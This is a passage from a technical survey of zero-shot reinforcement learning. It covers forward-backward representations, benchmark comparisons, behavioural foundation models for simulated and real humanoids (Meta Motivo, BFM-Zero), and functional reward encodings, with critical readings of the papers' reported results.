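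Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, work out how large $d$ must be for the theorem to apply exactly. If rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, the successor measure of a policy is a square table over state-action pairs. Zheng et al. show that this table always has full rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. A product of two factors with $d$ dimensions has rank at most $d$, so an exact factorisation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, which is 416 in the four-room maze. Touati and Ollivier had already proved that one dimension per state-action pair is enough.

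If the rewards depend only on the cell entered, as in Tasks B and C, the table has just 104 columns, so 104 dimensions suffice. In a continuous environment, both counts are infinite, so no network with a finite output can meet the theorem's condition.

With too few dimensions, some nonzero reward always has $z_r = 0$. The predicted value of every action is then 0, whatever the true values are, so the agent has no basis for choosing between actions on that task. Zheng and colleagues correctly conclude that the prediction error can be arbitrarily large, but this is less serious because the error is made large by scaling up the reward, which does not change the best policy.

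How much this matters depends on the task. With $d = 50$ in the 104-cell maze, and equal data from every cell, the backward features capture on average 50/104, or 48%, of the variation in a random reward like Task C. The agent optimises that part and ignores the rest. The features capture the same share of a single-goal reward on average, but the captured part usually peaks at or near the goal, so the agent still heads the right way. This is probably why FB does well on goals at dimensions far below what the theorem requires. For Task B, the features capture large patches of colour better than red and blue cells scattered side by side.

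### Policies and representations that depend on each other

Even with enough dimensions, training may not settle on the exact solution. $F$ determines the policies $\pi_z$, and the policies determine the successor measures that $F$ has to fit. In ordinary value learning, each exact update shrinks the distance between any two estimates by a factor of $\gamma$, so repeated updates converge to one answer. Zheng and colleagues prove that FB's update lacks this property. Applying the same rotation to $F$ and $B$ leaves $F^\top B$ unchanged but changes $F^\top z$, so $\pi_z$ may choose different actions. Two identical estimates of the successor measure can therefore lead to different updates. The standard proof of convergence doesn't apply to FB, and Zheng and colleagues leave open whether it converges.

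They also trained FB in an environment with three states and three actions, using nine dimensions so that a lack of capacity could not explain any errors. After 100,000 steps, the error in the successor measure was still about 0.04, and the policies still differed slightly from the optimal ones. Errors of this size don't necessarily make a policy perform poorly, but FB should have almost no error in an environment with only nine state-action pairs.

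Their alternative, one-step FB, removes $z$ from the forward network's input and takes the next action $a_+$ from the dataset instead of from $\pi_z$. $F$ and $B$ then describe a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data, and fitting them becomes an ordinary supervised problem. In the three-state environment, all errors fell to $10^{-7}$ or less within 40,000 steps. The policies are still $\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s, a)^\top z$.

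The drawback is that $F(s, a)^\top z_r$ is now the value of taking action $a$ and following the data policy afterwards. Choosing the best action by these values improves on the data policy once, whereas reaching an optimal policy may take many rounds of improvement. Suppose going left earns 1 and ends the episode, while going right leads to a hall with four doors, one of which earns 3 and the others nothing. If the data policy chose doors at random and the discount factor is 0.95, going right is worth $0.95 \times 0.75 = 0.71$, so the one-step agent goes left. An agent that expected to choose the best door would value going right at $0.95 \times 3 = 2.85$. More training cannot correct this, because the values are already accurate for the data policy.

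### Benchmarks of learned features

In 2023, Touati and colleagues ran the first systematic test, comparing feature-learning methods on 13 tasks in simulated-robot environments. They trained on ExORL, a collection of recordings of agents that explored without a task. They tested universal successor features with ten kinds of basic features, including random features; autoencoders, which compress a state so that a second network can reconstruct it; and features that help to predict which action connects two successive states. They compared the results with those of TD3, a standard offline algorithm, trained separately on each task with reward labels.

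FB did best and was the most consistent, reaching 85% of the yardstick's score with a good dataset. Of the ten alternatives, only Laplacian features, which change slowly along recorded transitions, came close, and the others were erratic across environments. Touati and colleagues note that the theoretical gap between FB and successor features is smaller than it looks, because at a finite $d$, FB is also optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of its features. FB's advantage is that a single criterion trains both $F$ and $B$. Setting $F = B = 0$ does not satisfy that criterion, because the visits they are trained to predict are never zero. The successor-feature equation can't be used alone to learn the basic features, because it is satisfied perfectly when they and the successor features are all zero.

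Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025), in *TD-JEPA*, learn the features by prediction instead of by factorising the successor measure directly. One encoder, $\phi$, compresses the current state, and another, $\psi$, produces the basic features that define tasks. A predictor $T$ then learns the discounted sum of future $\psi$ under each policy, which is its successor features:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| T(\phi(s), a, z) - \bar\psi(s_+) - \gamma \bar T(\bar\phi(s_+), a_+, z) \right\|^2\right]$$

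A second loss swaps the two encoders and uses its own predictor. Using separate encoders lets $\phi$ keep the joint angles that control requires while $\psi$ keeps, for example, the layout of a building. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the method, the features cannot collapse to zero from a suitable starting point and the method approximates the successor measure. The simplest form of the second proof assumes that moving from one state to another is as likely as moving back. Random movement in a maze can satisfy this assumption, but a policy that heads for a goal does not.

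The evaluation covered 65 tasks on 13 datasets, four from ExORL and nine from OGBench, with either state variables or camera images as input. Two of the baselines predict latent dynamics, meaning the representation of future states, under the policy that collected the data. One is RLDP, which Jajoo and colleagues (2025) published as a zero-shot method. The other is BYOL-γ, a multi-step predictor by Lawson and colleagues that Bagatella and colleagues adapted to zero-shot use. The ExORL figures are average returns out of 1,000, and those for OGBench are success rates in percent.

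| Benchmark and input | FB | RLDP | BYOL-γ | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL, state variables | 648 | 610 | 645 | 661 |
| ExORL, images | 456 | 526 | 582 | 629 |
| OGBench, state variables | 39 | 27 | 30 | 38 |
| OGBench, images | 40 | 39 | 42 | 41 |

TD-JEPA has a clear advantage on ExORL with images, and elsewhere it is about level with the best method. The two simpler methods that predict latent dynamics are strong baselines on images, beating FB on ExORL and roughly matching it on OGBench, but they are weaker on OGBench with state variables. A version of TD-JEPA with a single shared encoder did nearly as well as the full method, though separate encoders helped more often than not.

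The averages also include tasks that hardly any method can do. Every OGBench task is to reach a goal. On the 3×3 button puzzle with state variables, FB succeeded in 5% of attempts and TD-JEPA in 16%, while Jeon and Lee's goal-conditioned method succeeded in 98%.

Zheng and colleagues tested one-step FB on ten domains from the same two benchmarks. They report an average improvement over FB of 24% in their abstract, but 1.4 times FB's score in their summary of the results table. The ten ratios in the table average 1.43, or 1.18 without two robots, a four-legged one and an arm whose scores are very low throughout. One-step FB beat FB in eight of the ten domains, though several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

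The baseline raises a larger doubt. Bagatella and colleagues obtained far better scores from FB in domains with the same names.

| Domain, state variables | FB, 2025 tests | FB, 2026 tests | One-step FB, 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 812 | 400 | 379 |
| Cheetah | 673 | 271 | 378 |
| Quadruped | 596 | 246 | 645 |
| Large ant maze | 37 | 25 | 30 |
| Single cube | 50 | 2 | 3 |

The set-ups differ, so the columns are not strictly comparable. Bagatella and colleagues gave every method a separate state encoder and found that this improved the older methods on average. TD-JEPA scored 785 on the walker in their implementation, against 316 in Zheng and colleagues'. Even so, in four of these five domains, the gap between the two versions of FB is larger than the gain from the one-step change. There is good evidence that one-step FB trains more stably, but much weaker evidence that it outperforms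 a well-tuned FB.

### The best features depend on the expected tasks

If a short vector cannot represent every reward, the best features lose only the least important ones. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, makes this precise by assuming a probability distribution over tasks, called a prior, and maximising the average return on tasks drawn from it. Any rule that turns rewards into short vectors gives many rewards the same vector $z$, and Ollivier proves that the best policy for a given $z$ is the optimal policy for the average of all the rewards that share it. For example, if a reward in one cell and a reward in its neighbour are equally likely and share a $z$, their average is half a reward in each cell, and the best policy is to step back and forth between them.

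The best features depend on the prior over rewards. Under a white-noise prior, the reward in each state is independent of the rewards in all other states, as in Task C. Under a smoothness prior, states that follow each other in the data tend to have similar rewards. A third prior puts the whole reward on one random goal, and a fourth uses several random goals with random positive or negative weights. Ollivier shows that an algorithm can train the features directly for any of these priors or for a mixture of them.

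The usual method for successor features replaces the reward with its closest weighted sum of features and then optimises that sum. This method is the best one under a white-noise prior. The training objective for that prior is almost identical to that of VISR, which Hansen and colleagues tested on Atari games. A drawback of dense priors like this one is that the best features under some of them are unexpectedly narrow.

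A prior over tasks also implies a distribution of task vectors for training, and a network is unlikely to be accurate for vectors unlike those it was trained on. Touati and Ollivier drew the task vector $z$ from a rescaled Gaussian. Ollivier's analysis offers a justification for this choice, because white-noise rewards produce Gaussian task vectors, with equal spread in every direction if the features are orthonormal.

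The vector for a goal $g$ is $B(g)$. In 50 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.14 with the vector of any particular goal, so random sampling alone provides little training for the policies that reach goals. Zheng and colleagues follow common practice and draw half of their training vectors at random and build the other half from the $B$ vectors of recorded states. In Ollivier's terms, this is roughly a mixture of the white-noise and goal priors. Someone who knows more about the coming tasks can sample their vectors.

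### States and actions missing from the data

No prior can make up for states missing from the data. The factorisation multiplies $F^\top B$ by $\rho(s')$, so it predicts no visits to a cell with $\rho = 0$ under any policy, and the cell's reward does not enter the average that defines $z_r$. Touati and Ollivier acknowledge that their method assumes a good exploration strategy or a good dataset. In their robot-arm and Ms. Pac-Man experiments, they collected data during training, and the agent explored mostly by following $\pi_z$ for random $z$.

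Actions missing from the data cause a different error, the overestimation that also affects offline goal-conditioned learning. FB's target uses the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, even if the data contain no example of that action there. In FB, this error can arise separately for every $z$.

One remedy is to make the estimates pessimistic. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) does this with a penalty that lowers the values of actions outside the data. The penalty improved performance on small, narrow datasets and did not reduce it on broad ones.

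Another approach is to keep the policy close to the data by rewarding it for imitating recorded actions. Zheng and colleagues tried several strengths of imitation and kept the best for each domain. On the four ExORL domains, whose data come from wide exploration, the best strength for both FB and one-step FB was zero. On the four OGBench domains with state variables, it was between 0.03 and 0.3. Imitation thus helps when the data cover a narrow range of behaviour, but it also worsens performance on tasks that require behaviour unlike that in the data.

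One-step FB avoids part of the problem because its targets use only recorded next actions. Its policy can still choose actions that are missing from the data, so it also needed imitation on OGBench.

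## A humanoid given goals, rewards or motions

A humanoid body is a much harder test for forward-backward representations than a maze or a two-legged walker, because almost any untrained movement ends in a fall. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained Meta Motivo to control a simulated humanoid, then gave it tasks as rewards, goal poses and motion clips. Meta Motivo is a behavioural foundation model, a family of policies that trains without task rewards and receives a task vector at test time. Thirty times a second, the policy takes a state of 358 numbers describing the body's pose and velocities and outputs 69 numbers that set the joints' targets.

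### Why plain forward-backward training fails here

Tirinzoni and colleagues first let the ordinary FB method collect its own data with this body. It learned roughly how to stand up, but not how to stay standing. It reached none of the 50 goal poses, tracked none of the motions, and averaged 24 out of a possible 300 on the reward tasks.

FB learns only about states the agent visits, and here the agent explored by adding random noise to each joint's command. Random moves in the four-room maze eventually take the agent through a doorway, but random joint movements almost never make the humanoid take a step, so the data mostly show it falling and lying down. Policies produced from features learned on this data explore no better.

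Rewarding variety did not help either. METRA trains policies to behave as differently from each other as possible, and they learned to meet that objective by lying still on the floor in many different positions.

### How recorded human motion steers the policies

Tirinzoni and colleagues took their data from AMASS, a large collection of human movement recorded by motion capture. They trained on 8,902 clips, totalling 29 hours, and held back 990 for testing. They removed clips in which people interact with objects. The clips record the body's positions but not the joint commands that would produce the movement, so the agent cannot simply copy actions.

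Their method, FB-CPR, adds a discriminator, a classifier that compares the agent's behaviour with the clips.

1. It takes a short stretch of a clip, eight states long, and averages the backward features $B(s)$ over those states. The result is a task vector $z$ for that movement.
2. The discriminator $D(s, z)$ sees states from clips paired with the clip's vector, and states that the policy $\pi_z$ visited paired with $z$. It learns to output a high number for the clips and a low one for the policy.
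3. The agent receives $\log \frac{D}{1 - D}$ as a reward for each state, and a separate value network, $Q_D$, learns the discounted sum of these rewards.
4. The policy learns to choose actions that maximise a weighted sum of the FB value and the imitation value:

$$F(s, a, z)^\top z + \alpha\, Q_D(s, a, z)$$

If a state is four times as common in the clip as in the policy's own behaviour, the best discriminator outputs 0.8 and the reward is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If it is a quarter as common, the reward is −1.39. Once the policy visits every state as often as the clip does, the reward is zero everywhere.

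The discriminator needs $z$ as an input. Without it, a policy whose vector means "sit" could walk and still pass, as long as the walk looked human. Removing $z$ from the discriminator made tracking worse and left reward scores about the same. Dropping the FB value from the policy's objective lowered both tracking and reward scores, so the method relies on more than imitation.

The imitation term may make the policy accept less reward to stay close to the clips, so even a perfect factorisation would no longer guarantee the best policy for every reward.

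The choice of training vectors also favours human movement. About 60% come from clips, 20% from states the agent has reached and 20% from random directions. In Ollivier's terms, this mix is a prior under which most tasks resemble recorded human movement. Training on random directions alone made performance much worse, while training on clips alone lowered performance on the reward tasks without improving tracking.

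### Three ways to prompt one policy

Goal poses and rewards become task vectors much as in ordinary FB. A goal pose includes zero velocity for every body part, so the prompt means "be in this pose and hold still".

Given a reward, the agent averages $B(s)\,r(s)$ over 100,000 states from its training data, but Tirinzoni and colleagues found that weighting each state by $e^{10 r(s)}$ worked better. A state with a reward of 1 then counts about 300 times as much as one with a reward of 0.5, instead of twice as much. The resulting vector technically describes a different task, with the reward $r e^{10r}$, in which almost only the highest-reward states matter.

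To follow a motion clip, the agent computes a new vector at every step by averaging $B$ over the next few states of the clip. The context therefore changes during the episode, at times set by the clip. This lets the policy follow a sequence such as "sit down, then stand up", which a single reward on body states cannot express, for the same reason it cannot express Task D.

### Scores against specialists and a planner

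The evaluation used 45 reward tasks, 50 goal poses and the 990 held-out clips. No reward function appeared in training, so all 45 reward tasks were new in that sense, but 38 of the goal poses came from training clips and 12 from held-out ones.

An episode lasts 300 steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. A goal counts as reached if the body comes close enough to the pose at any time, and a clip counts as tracked only if the body stays close to it throughout. The table includes two specialists. TD3 is trained from scratch for each reward and each pose, and PHC, a motion-tracking method, is trained separately on each clip. The planner searches with the true simulator. Goal-TD3 is one goal-conditioned policy for all poses, and ASE is an earlier method that combines motion data with learned skills.

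| Agent | Average return on rewards | Goals reached (%) | Held-out clips tracked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialist for each task | 250 | 95 | 94 |
| Planner with the true simulator | 179 | 73 | not tested |
| Goal-TD3 | not applicable | 44 | 91 |
| ASE | 106 | 22 | 40 |
| FB-CPR | 152 | 48 | 83 |
| FB-CPR, larger network | 180 | 66 | 84 |

One policy family thus matches a dedicated goal-conditioned policy on poses, comes fairly close to it on tracking and can also be given rewards, which that policy cannot. It falls well short of the specialists on poses and rewards. Computing the vector and acting for a whole episode took 12 seconds, compared with at least 30 minutes for the planner.

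FB-CPR tracked 83% of the training clips too, so its success rate shows no generalisation gap. But the held-out clips are a tenth of the same collections and show the same kinds of movement, so this is weaker evidence of generalisation than it seems. Success also varied widely between collections, from 96% on the 318 test clips of the largest one to 24% on five handball clips.

### Which tasks lie close to the motion data

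The reward scores vary just as much. The table gives each method's return on a task as a percentage of the return of a TD3 agent trained on that task.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Planner | FB-CPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 2 | 82 | 89 |
| Walking and running | 8 | 102 | 87 |
| Sitting, lying, crouching, splits | 6 | 88 | 71 |
| Moving with a low pelvis | 4 | 100 | 67 |
| Raising the arms | 9 | 36 | 57 |
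| Crawling | 8 | 54 | 48 |
| Spinning | 6 | 85 | 40 |
| Jumping | 1 | 74 | 38 |
| Handstand | 1 | 1 | 16 |

The data contain many examples of people standing, walking and running. Combinations of familiar movements also work. On nine tasks that required walking forward with the arms at set heights, FB-CPR earned 74% of TD3's return.

Fast crawling, handstands and spins around some axes are farther from the motion data. With its spine half a metre up, the policy earned 90% of TD3's return for holding a crawling position but 8% for crawling forward at speed. TD3 earned 292 out of 300 on the fast crawl, so the humanoid's body can do the task well. Tirinzoni and colleagues say that the method struggles far from the motion data and give movements on the ground as an example.

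Distance from the data cannot be the whole explanation, though. The policy never reached 16 of the 50 goal poses, including all seven sitting and lying poses, a push-up and both handstands. Only 12 poses came from held-out clips, so at least four of the 16 were in the training motions. The dedicated goal-conditioned policy also failed on every sitting and lying pose, whereas a TD3 agent trained on just one of them always reached it. Including a pose in the data is evidently not enough when the movement is hard to learn alongside thousands of others.

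No experiment here separates the two causes. Tirinzoni and colleagues did not measure how far each reward task lies from the nearest clip, and the tasks that seem farthest are often also the hardest to balance. Their experiment with a simpler two-legged walker separates demonstration tasks from test tasks more cleanly. Experts demonstrated 48 reward tasks, and the test used 42 others. On those, FB-CPR reached 71% of an expert's return, and FB trained on broad exploratory data reached 52%. But all 90 tasks are forms of running, spinning and crawling that differ in speed and direction, so this test is also close to the data.

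### What people thought of the movements

Fifty people watched pairs of clips, one from FB-CPR and one from a TD3 agent trained for that task, without knowing which was which. On the reward tasks they found FB-CPR more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. On goal poses the figures were 69% and 6%. They judged that the two agents solved the reward tasks about equally often, though TD3 had much higher returns.

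The agreement on success suggests that part of the gap in returns reflects details of the reward formulas that viewers do not care about. The naturalness result is less informative, because only FB-CPR had seen human movement. A reward for "move fast" doesn't specify how to move, so FB-CPR draws on the human motion clips it was trained on. Given only that reward, it ran forwards, probably because most running clips show people doing so. Relying on the clips helps when a person wants the usual way of doing something, but gets in the way when the task calls for an unusual one.

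### From simulation to a physical robot

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the Unitree G1, a real humanoid with 29 joints. They trained the policy entirely in simulation, with 40 motion recordings totalling 2.4 hours, about a twelfth as much data as Meta Motivo used.

A robot cannot measure everything that is available in simulation, so the policy receives only a short history of joint readings, body rotation, the direction of gravity and its own actions. The networks that train it receive the full simulated state. The simulator also varies masses, friction and joint offsets and pushes the robot at random, so that the policy does not rely on one version of the physics. Extra penalties discourage jerky commands, slipping feet and joints near their limits. Removing these penalties hardly changed the scores in simulation but made the real robot highly unstable,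 so simulation scores alone are a poor guide to whether such a policy will work on hardware.

The deployable model was about 2% worse at tracking, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse on rewards than an idealised version with full observations and no randomised physics. Li and colleagues also tested the model on 175 motions and 10 poses from AMASS, which was not used in training. The error was about the same on the new motions as on the training ones, but a third higher on the new poses, roughly 16 degrees per joint instead of 12 if the error is spread evenly. They warn that the comparison is loose because the two sets differ in difficulty.

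On the robot itself, one model followed walks, dances, fighting moves and motions extracted from ordinary video. It moved between goal poses and, when given a physically impossible one, settled near it. Reward prompts made it walk in a given direction, turn, sit, crouch or raise its arms, and adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with raised arms. After people kicked it, pushed it or pulled it to the ground, it returned to its pose.

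Li and colleagues judged most of this by eye. They report measurements for six motions, all dances, walks or marches, with an average error about 40% larger than in simulation. They give the difference as 0.0117 radians per joint, but they calculated this by dividing a Euclidean distance by 29 instead of by the square root of 29. Spread evenly over the joints, the difference is about 0.06 radians, or 3.6 degrees, which is still small. They report no success rate for goals or rewards on the hardware.

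### The data and the prompt as separate limits

Two further experiments by Li and colleagues show that the choice of training motions affects which tasks work. When they trained on 6.5 hours of AMASS instead of the original 2.4 hours, reward scores fell, probably because the original recordings contain more of the walking that the reward tasks require. On motions from other parts of AMASS, larger networks soon stopped improving the results of the model trained on the original recordings. Each comparison used a single training run. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a later system, ScaleBFM, which trains a goal-conditioned humanoid policy directly, and reports that motion data and network size have to grow together.

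The states used to compute a reward's vector also affect how good the resulting policy is. States from the recordings gave better policies for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, while states the agent had generated itself gave better ones for turning, crouching and walking low.

Sometimes the policy family contains a good behaviour, but the task vector computed from the prompt doesn't produce it. A model with 1,024-dimensional task vectors did badly on some walking rewards, but it matched or beat the smaller models after a search over vectors. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explores better ways to compute the vector.

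Searching for a better task vector also helped in two cases where the G1's zero-shot policy fell short. With a 4 kg weight fixed to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds. Li and colleagues then tried many variations of the task vector in simulation, kept the best and repeated the process. With the resulting vector, the robot stood for over 15 seconds. A similar search over a sequence of vectors cut the tracking error of a leap under changed friction by about 29%. Neither result is zero-shot, because the searches needed new trials in a simulator, although the networks stayed the same.

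### Tasks that no prompt can describe

The backward features describe only the robot's body, which rules out some tasks regardless of the motion data. *BeJEPA* (2026) points out that BFM-Zero's goals leave out the robot's position in the world and its heading. The policy can be told to "walk forwards" but not to "go to the far corner and face the window", so Task A, the simplest task in the maze, can't be specified. *BeJEPA* also learns to represent position, and it outperforms a version of BFM-Zero retrained with position as an input. *P-BFM* (2026) lets the policy perceive the terrain and adapt its steps to the ground, while a reward still specifies the task. *OMG* (2026) covers an earlier stage, turning language or audio into a motion for a humanoid to follow.

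Contact with objects is the clearest case of a task far from the training data. *Latent Jacobian Steer* (Swaminathan, Sood and colleagues, 2026) tested the unchanged BFM-Zero policy on climbing over a hurdle, lifting a shutter and passing beneath it, and opening a door while carrying a cube. A reward for the height of a shutter has no task vector, because the shutter is not part of the state. The paper therefore described each task as a series of physical effects and searched for task vectors in a simulator that could measure those effects.

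Searching directly over the 256-number task vector never lifted the shutter. Adding changes to the joint commands got the robot through, but it crawled on its torso. The paper's method proposes a change in the joint commands, uses the policy's derivative to estimate which change in the task vector would produce it, and tests the result in simulation. The robot then lifted the shutter, crossed on its feet and stood up. With this method, the frozen policy produced every command, so it could already make the necessary movements, but finding them required a simulator, a hand-written description of each stage and repeated search during the task.

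## Functional reward encoding, which conditions on samples of any reward function

Successor features and forward-backward representations lose any part of a reward that is not a weighted sum of their features. *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces functional reward encoding (FRE), which avoids this restriction. A person can compute the value of any reward function in a handful of recorded states. FRE feeds these state-reward pairs to a neural network, which compresses them into a task vector for the policy.

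### From reward samples to a task vector

Training needs reward-free data and a supply of random reward functions. For each reward function, it repeats these steps.

1. It draws 32 states from the data and computes the reward in each.
2. The encoder, a transformer network, takes in the 32 pairs as an unordered set. For every entry of the task vector $z$ it outputs a mean and a spread, and $z$ is a random draw from the resulting Gaussian.
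3. The decoder, a smaller network, receives $z$ and one new state, and predicts the reward there. It does this separately for eight states that differ from the encoder's 32.
4. Both networks change so as to increase the objective below.

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{8} \log q\big(r(s_k) \mid s_k, z\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid \text{32 samples}) \,\big\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\right]$$

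The first term is higher when the predictions are more accurate, and in practice the method minimises their squared error. The decoder predicts rewards for new states, so memorising the 32 rewards does not help the encoder. The vector has to capture a pattern that extends to other states.

The second term, with $\beta = 0.01$, penalises the information in $z$. An entry of $z$ that has mean 0 and spread 1 whatever the samples are carries no information and adds no penalty. An entry with mean 1 and spread 0.1 has a divergence of 2.3, which adds a penalty of 0.023, so this precision lowers the loss only if it reduces the prediction error by more than that. Because $z$ is drawn at random, neighbouring vectors also have to decode to similar rewards, which should make it easier for a policy to generalise between them.

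The encoder trains on states and rewards, without actions or transitions, so it keeps any information that helps predict rewards, even if that information makes no difference to behaviour. In Task B, tripling the rewards for red and blue cells leaves the best policy unchanged, but the encoder must still distinguish the two versions.

### Training the policy on a frozen encoder

Once the encoder's loss stops improving, Frans and colleagues freeze it and train the policy and its value functions. Each step draws new random rewards, encodes 32 samples of each into $z$, and updates the values with the true reward:

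$$Q(s, a, z) \leftarrow r(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a', z)$$

Frans and colleagues use implicit Q-learning, which replaces the maximum over actions with the lopsided loss that offline goal-conditioned learners use. They found that freezing the encoder was important for estimating values correctly. If the encoder kept changing, the reward that a given $z$ stands for would change too, and the values learned for that $z$ would go out of date.

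Many zero-shot methods draw $z$ first and can then only approximate the reward it encodes, as *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out. FRE draws the reward first, so it can train on the reward's exact values, although different rewards can still be encoded as the same vector.

Di Ventura and colleagues class FRE as a direct method, because it learns the values of the best policy for each reward without learning which states that policy visits. It therefore lacks the successor features that GPI uses to score old policies on a new reward. At test time, the agent encodes 32 labelled states and acts, relying on the policy network to interpolate between the rewards it trained on.

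### The assumption moves to the training mixture

FRE accepts samples of any reward function that depends on the state, but it learns to interpret them by training on random reward functions. Frans and colleagues argue that these functions need some structure, because completely random ones cannot be compressed. They use three kinds of random function in equal parts.

| Random reward | How training builds it |
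|---|---|
| Single goal | −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal state from the data, then 0 |
| Linear function | the inner product of the state and a random vector, each entry of which has a 90% chance of being zero |
| Small network | the output of a two-layer network with random weights, limited to between −1 and 1 |

In goal-reaching tasks, the encoder's samples always include the goal state. Otherwise, 32 random draws from the 104-cell maze would miss a given goal 73% of the time, and every sampled reward would then be −1. The linear rewards for a simulated ant leave out its position in the maze because the scale of the coordinates made training unstable.

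This mixture has the same role as the list of features in successor features. Suppose the red and blue cells of Task B are scattered around the maze, and the state is only a cell's coordinates. A linear function changes steadily across the maze and a small random network usually varies smoothly, so neither prepares the encoder for rewards on isolated coloured cells. Given samples with a reward of 1 on five red cells, the encoder could still have no basis for predicting a reward on the sixth. A designer who knew that colours would matter could add random colour rewards to the mixture. Frans and colleagues tried a similar addition, using random functions of only the ant's position or velocity, and did not need to change the algorithm.

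The FRE paper calls its choice of mixture somewhat ad hoc. Ollivier adds that it is unclear how sensitive the results are to the use of random networks. He also argues that even uninformative priors lead to informative features, because the environment's dynamics shape the features. FRE's encoder cannot benefit from this because it trains without the dynamics.

### What each part of the mixture contributes

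Frans and colleagues trained agents on every subset of the three kinds of reward function, each with the same total budget. They tested them on the ant, a four-legged robot that had to reach a location, move in a given direction, collect rewards laid out by a noise generator, or follow paths such as a loop or the central corridor. Scores are normalised to 100.

| Training rewards | Goals | Directions | Noise | Paths | Average |
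|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |
| Goals and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| Goals and networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 |
| Linear and networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Linear only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Goals only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Networks only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |

The full mixture has the highest average, but dropping the random networks lowers it by only 0.4 points, much less than the variation of about 7 points between training runs. Including the networks raised scores on noise and paths and lowered them by about as much on goals and directions. The other two kinds of reward are clearly necessary, since the goal score falls to 8 without goals and the direction score falls to 5 without linear rewards.

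Frans and colleagues conclude that performance grows with the variety of training rewards. The table better supports the narrower conclusion that an agent does well on a type of test reward if it trained on something similar. The ant's state includes its velocity, so a reward for moving in one direction is probably close to a random linear function of the state. An agent trained only on goals also scores higher on goals than one trained on the full mixture, 66 to 49, so adding variety can lower performance on one type of reward when the training budget is fixed.

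Paths are the exception, because the agent trained on only linear rewards still scored 50.5 on them, even though none of those rewards depended on position. Frans and colleagues do not explain this result.

### Results by type of test reward

The main comparison used three sets of offline data. The ant's data came from D4RL, an older benchmark than OGBench. The ExORL data covered a two-legged walker and a cheetah. Both had to match a recorded state or to walk or run, and the cheetah also had to walk or run backwards. In the third set, a robot arm in a kitchen had seven tasks, such as opening a microwave.

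The forward-backward (FB) and successor-feature (SF) agents used Touati and colleagues' code. GCIQL, which learns values, and GCBC, which copies actions, can only be given goals. OPAL learns skills by imitation and isn't zero-shot, because it tried ten skills on each test task and kept the best. Every score is an average over five training runs.

| Test reward | FRE | FB | SF | GCIQL | GCBC | OPAL |
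|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, goals | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 40.0 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Ant, directions | 55.2 | 4.8 | 6.5 | – | – | 39.4 |
| Ant, noise | 21.3 | 9.7 | 8.5 | – | – | 27.3 |
| Ant, loop | 67.2 | 46.6 | 13.6 | – | – | 44.4 |
| Ant, edges | 60.0 | 23.5 | 2.2 | – | – | 85.0 |
| Ant, centre | 64.4 | 70.3 | 39.4 | – | – | 58.1 |
| Walker, goals | 94 | 58 | 100 | 92 | 52 | 88 |
| Cheetah, goals | 58 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 14 | 0 |
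| Walker, velocity | 34 | 64 | 38 | – | – | 8 |
| Cheetah, velocity | 20 | 51 | 25 | – | – | 17 |
| Kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 | 59 | 35 | 26 |
| Average of the three domains | 57 | 24 | 18 | – | – | 33 |

According to Frans and colleagues, earlier methods were competitive on goals or on structured rewards but not on both, and FRE was the first to solve both kinds of task consistently. The claim about earlier methods mostly holds. GCIQL is strong on goals but can't be given any other kind of task. FB scores highest on velocity but close to zero on the ant's and the cheetah's goals. The walker is an exception, since SF beat FRE on both of its rows.

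The second half is too strong. On velocity, FRE came last of the three zero-shot methods for both bodies, although its encoder received the relevant speeds as extra inputs. It scored 20 on the cheetah's velocity tasks and 21 on noise, which is too low to count as solving them. On the cheetah's goals it scored 58, against 100 for GCIQL. FRE does have the highest minimum score, at 20, while every other method that ran on all the tasks scored 8 or less on at least one. The ant's path scores are weak evidence either way, because the results for the loop and the centre varied by 36 points or more between runs for both FRE and FB.

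The average gives the kitchen as much weight as the six ant tasks together, and FRE's largest lead over FB and SF is in the kitchen. FB and SF had two disadvantages unrelated to linear rewards. Their base algorithm has no mechanism for avoiding actions missing from the data, which hurts less on ExORL's broad recordings, and they received the ant's raw coordinates, whereas the other methods received them sorted into 32 bins. FB did far better in OGBench's large ant maze in later tests by Bagatella and colleagues, so its 0% here is probably due more to the set-up than to how it represents rewards.

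FRE also used fewer reward samples than FB and SF (32 against 5,120), which helps if a person has to label each state by hand.

### Function encoders

Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, also turn reward samples into a vector, but with an average in place of a transformer. They train $b = 100$ networks $g_1, \dots, g_b$ as basis functions. With an input space of volume $V$, the vector of a function $f$ has the entries

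$$c_i = \frac{V}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} f(x)\, g_i(x)$$

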